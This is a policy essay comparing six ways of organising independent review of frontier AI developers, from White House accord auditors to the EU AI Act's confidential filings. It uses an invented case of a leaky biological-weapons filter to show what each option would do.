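Serious incidents need more care, because a full description might help someone repeat them. A company can usually say straight away that an incident happened, roughly how serious it was and who might be affected, and withhold the technical details until it has fixed the problem. Software security researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. A similar deadline for AI incidents would give developers time to act, and a reviewer who had seen the full record could confirm that any longer delay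 was for security rather than to avoid embarrassment.

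## The institutional options for frontier AI compared

Governments and companies are trying or proposing six ways to organise the review of frontier AI. They differ most in what happens after a reviewer finds a problem, so this section follows one invented case through all six. In it, a developer claims that its filter against questions about biological weapons lets through no more than 1 attempt in 1,000. Two weeks before the release date, a reviewer makes 3,000 varied attempts and 30 succeed, or 1 in 100. The developer thinks the reviewer was unusually skilful and wants to release the model on time.

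### Auditors hired under the White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its text is one page long. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they break into systems they shouldn't touch. An internal team checks that the controls work, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

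According to Stan, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board committees is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January.

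An auditor hired in December may have no standard to audit against until the end of January, and the company will write that standard itself. Nobody has set a date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without completing an audit.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and their contract determines what the auditor may see. The reports go to the board, and none of the four layers provides for publishing them. The most similar older institution is the European notified body, but no government has approved these auditors, and the developer can sell its model without their certificate.

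Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the signatories never defined who may do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. The objection is still sound. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest when it audited Enron while also selling it consulting services.

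The best argument for the accord is speed. The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, while Congress has passed nothing comparable. The companies also accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The best argument against the accord is that nobody can enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

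In the invented case, the auditor reports to the company and its board committee. A conscientious board might well delay the release, but managers would also tell it that the test was unfairly hard. The public would not know that the board had faced the choice unless the auditor's contract allowed publication.

### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

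An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and give the auditor unredacted material. Developers would also have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and let the state's attorney general see the full one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

The closest precedent is the old audit scheme in Gujarat, where audits were also compulsory but the plants chose and paid the auditors, and false readings were common. False reports on that scale seem unlikely in frontier AI, because a developer attracts far more attention than a textile plant and its auditor has a more valuable reputation to lose. But the Gujarat scheme shows that requiring an audit by law doesn't ensure that it is honest.

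The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and others want audits to be compulsory because companies can abandon voluntary commitments. They wrote to Senate leaders that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). One of the signatories, FAR.AI, tests AI models itself. The groups also want the government to write binding safety standards, which auditors could then check companies against.

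The main weakness is timing, because an auditor who comes once a year will miss most releases. OpenAI released three GPT-6 models in September alone. In our case, the auditor would find the weak filter before release only by luck. Even then, the audit requirement wouldn't by itself let anyone stop the release. The audit would, however, leave a damaging document in the company's files that an attorney general or an injured person's lawyer might read later. That gives the company a reason to fix the filter, though a weaker one if it expects no accident. The public might eventually read a redacted account of the audit under rules like those in SB 1047.

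### Licensed reviewers under a supervising body

A pledge or a legal duty alone does not stop a developer from hiring a poor auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose a PCAOB-style overseer that could remove such auditors under government-approved standards. They also want AI evaluators to start their own accreditation programme, with different tiers and endorsements for specialities. Some of the authors work for UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which sell certification and would probably get more business from such a scheme.

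Another author works for Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes what it calls independent verification organisations. In Fathom's model, a government decides which outcomes matter and licenses several private bodies to work out how to test for them. Developers volunteer for verification, and those that pass get some protection if someone later sues them. Companies would like that protection, but it's also the riskiest part of the plan. If developers choose their verifier, a lenient one could attract customers by selling an easy defence in court.

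The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, required independent audits and set stricter rules for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI backed the audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, hasn't formally joined the new version.

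*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two others. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. In our case, a verifier could tell the regulator that the filter fails 1 time in 100, ten times as often as the developer claims. The regulator could then block the release, but it would first have to decide, without a fixed standard, whether that failure rate is dangerous.

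Anthropic circulated a very different draft, which *Politico* published in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the draft also required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The reporters who took an imaginary hip implant to European notified bodies found something similar, even though governments had approved those bodies.

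Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court. It would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the court would defer to neither the government nor the evaluator. The court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. Two weeks is very little time to prepare and win such a case, so our developer would probably release on schedule.

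There is a reasonable argument for involving a court. A government that can stop a release alone could use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with the administration's treatment of it in mind. An emergency order that a judge reviews within days would protect companies from such abuse without leaving the public exposed in the meantime. Hashim also praises the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

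The draft would have overridden Illinois's SB 315 and the California and New York laws. Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would revise it. None of the three bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

Financial auditing is the obvious model for licensed reviewers. The main danger, as the PCAOB's cuts and new leadership since 2025 show, is that the supervising body can itself become weak, so that the licence reassures people more than it should. Licensing also does little to stop a developer from picking the most agreeable reviewer if it can still choose among licensees.

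### Government examiners

Government testing of frontier models is voluntary for now. In Britain, AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, does similar work.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a process for early government access to AI models. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains that developers would voluntarily provide a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials would use that time to find and address cybersecurity threats, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, one of the council's experts, called the order a promising step with plenty of "implementation headaches".

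PPC Land describes the order as a full circle, because Trump had revoked President Biden's more demanding AI order 17 months earlier. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all welcomed the new order, according to Fortune (2026). Their approval is unsurprising because the process is voluntary, but it suggests that a month of government testing is tolerable.

A case close to ours arose in April, when AISI broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards and couldn't verify OpenAI's fix. Under a voluntary arrangement, the government learns of the weakness early and the company decides what to do about it. The public may hear about it if either chooses to publish.

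The draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would change this a great deal. As Hashim and his co-authors describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the public, or even the company's own staff, could use them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

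CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. This power goes well beyond checking a company's claims, and some people who want strict testing may not want an agency to have it.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argues that "No industry gets to police itself" and that people's safety shouldn't depend on a company's promise. Maloy argues more mildly that companies should be able to show they have done their homework, with outsiders to check it. Both want states to remain free to set stronger protections.

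The evaluators would resemble the teams that bank regulators assign to the largest banks, backed by a power like the FDA's to keep a product off the market. In our case, they might find the weak filter themselves, and the Commerce Secretary could stop the release that day. The public would probably learn that the government had blocked a model. Whether it also learned the reason would depend on how much of their work the final law let the evaluators publish.

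Senator Adam Schiff introduced another bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September, he had praised the idea of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, but independent verification organisations would do the testing. This is close to the FDA's programme for private reviewers, in which a private firm makes a recommendation and the agency decides. Our developer couldn't release its model until the government was satisfied. Hashim and his co-authors think such licensing would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so the present system may be less voluntary in practice than on paper.

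A strong argument for government examiners is that a developer can't dismiss them. They can also compare companies, as bank examiners do when they review several banks at once. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, staff and agility. Examiners may also act too late, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank despite seeing many of its problems. A power to block releases is useful only if officials are willing to use it against an important company on incomplete evidence.

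The SAFE AI Act also has a timing problem. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028.

### Company staff who answer to the regulator

No government has yet proposed an ODA for AI, in which a developer's own employees would make findings on a regulator's behalf, as Boeing's unit members do. But the six signatories of the accord are about to create teams that look rather similar. By the end of December, each should have employees assigned to check that its safety controls work.

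The accord's internal teams resemble Boeing's unit mostly in the work they are assigned. Boeing's unit members need the FAA's approval, can speak to its staff directly and have a legal duty to act independently. The accord provides for none of this, and its teams report to a committee of their company's own board.

California's SB 53 already protects certain AI employees who report a serious danger, so a member of an internal team there may be able to warn the state's attorney general. But the law doesn't require them to, and an employee who must decide alone whether a failure rate of 1 in 100 justifies a report will often decide that it doesn't.

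In our case, an internal team under the accord would tell its managers and the board, and the company would decide. If the person responsible had duties like a unit member's, they would have to refuse to approve the filter and could explain why to the regulator, which could then delay the release. The public would probably hear nothing either way.

The case for delegating review to company staff is stronger in AI than the 737 MAX might lead people to expect. Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers, and they can inspect the weights and training records without adding to the risk of a leak. They are also there every day, so they could notice a loosened filter the same day it is changed.

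The case against it is that Boeing's staff had most of these advantages too, and the FAA still didn't learn what it needed to know about MCAS. The FAA had detailed rules for Boeing's staff to apply and engineers who could check some of their work. But an AI regulator would start with few settled standards and a small staff, so it would probably delegate more than it could oversee.

### Confidential filings in the European Union

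The European Union's AI Act already binds developers that sell powerful general-purpose models there. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

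A developer that follows the code sends the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of its most powerful models. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and includes any available reports by outside evaluators. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The developer publishes a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks.

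The code also calls for independent external evaluation, with two exceptions. Developers are exempt if their model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, because repeating a full evaluation for a minor update would waste the time of a few hundred specialists, and developers can't hire evaluators who aren't available. But the developer makes the first judgement on whether either exception applies, and one in a hurry could use an evaluator's temporary staff shortage as an excuse to skip external evaluation.

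Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and it can test a model or appoint independent experts to test it. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

As with an FDA application, officials receive a confidential file, but the developer can release the model without their approval. In our case, the reviewer's finding should appear in the model report, which the AI Office may not receive until the day of the release. The Commission could then investigate and, in a serious case, have the model withdrawn. By then the model would have been in use with the weak filter for weeks or months, and if the developer had released the weights, withdrawing it would achieve little. The public might see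 a sentence about the problem in a summary.

Still, this is the only one of the six options in which a regulator with legal powers already routinely receives confidential safety files on frontier models. The Commission's power to appoint its own experts, which works much like a British skilled person review, is especially useful because those experts would be independent of the developer.

### The six options side by side

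The accord and the European rules are already in place. The row for audits required by law describes the usual form of that requirement. The rows for licensed reviewers and government examiners describe proposals, and the row for delegated staff describes how an AI version of the ODA might work.

| Option | Who chooses and pays the reviewer? | What may the reviewer see? | What does the public get? | Who checks the reviewer? | What follows from a bad finding? |
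|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the accord | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | Nothing, unless the contract allows it | Nobody outside the company | The board should see that the company fixes it |
| Audits required by law | Usually the developer | Enough to do the audit the law describes | Often a redacted report | The state, usually after something goes wrong | A record that prosecutors or courts may use later |
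| Licensed reviewers | Usually the developer, from a list | What the licensing rules require | A summary or redacted report | The supervising body, which can revoke a licence | The regulator may block the model, if the law gives it that power |
| Government examiners (SAFE AI Act draft) | The government assigns its own staff | Models before anyone uses them, from inside the company | Probably any blocking order, and little else for certain | Congress and the courts | The Commerce Secretary can block the release |
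| Staff with duties to a regulator | The developer pays them, and the regulator approves them | Nearly everything | Very little | The regulator, if it has enough staff | The employee refuses approval, and the regulator decides |
| European Union | The developer, though the Commission can appoint its own experts | "Appropriate" access for outsiders; the Commission can demand more | A summary where necessary | The AI Office | The Commission can order changes, withdraw the model or fine the developer |

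### Combinations that cover one another's gaps

Private reviewers have much of the expertise and governments have the authority, so the most natural arrangement is for private reviewers to run the tests and the government to make the decision. The MONITOR Act would work this way. At the FDA, however, staff often repeated the private reviewers' work, which wiped out the time savings. A better plan would be for the government to assign the reviewer, at a fixed fee, and repeat only a random sample of the tests, as researchers did in Gujarat. It could then gradually learn which reviewers to trust.

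Internal teams and outside reviewers also complement each other. Employees know which records exist, whereas an outsider may not know what to ask for. An outsider can publish criticism that would lose an employee a promotion. If the accord's internal teams had to answer an outside reviewer's questions truthfully and could speak to that reviewer without a manager present, the company would find it harder to keep a bad result within one department. The companies could make this small addition to the accord without waiting for Congress.

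Government examiners would benefit if a private reviewer also reported publicly on the same AI developer. Journalists and legislators would then have a reason to ask the examiners what they were doing, as outsiders did not with Silicon Valley Bank. The examiners and the reviewer would have to work separately, or they would soon miss the same problems.

Some combinations would add less scrutiny than they seem to. A developer could hire one firm to serve as its auditor under the accord, carry out its annual audit in Illinois and evaluate its models for the European Union. All three reviews would then reflect the opinion of a single firm, which could lose three contracts if it displeased the developer. Any flaw in that firm's tests would also affect all three reviews. Regulators could prevent this by requiring different reviewers, although the shortage of specialists makes that expensive.

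None of these combinations would necessarily settle our case within two weeks, but a much smaller rule might. Any reviewer who found a safeguard failing several times as often as the developer claimed would have to tell a named government office within two days. The developer would then have to hold the release until the office replied, for at most ten working days. If the reviewer reported on the second day, the wait would end by the sixteenth, so the release would slip by about two days at worst unless the office ordered a longer delay.

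A legislature could add this rule to any of the six options without first needing a licensing system or agreed safety standards. The office would need a few people who can judge a disputed test quickly. The rule would also give a reviewer who wants to keep a client another reason to describe 30 failures in 3,000 attempts as roughly what the company had expected.
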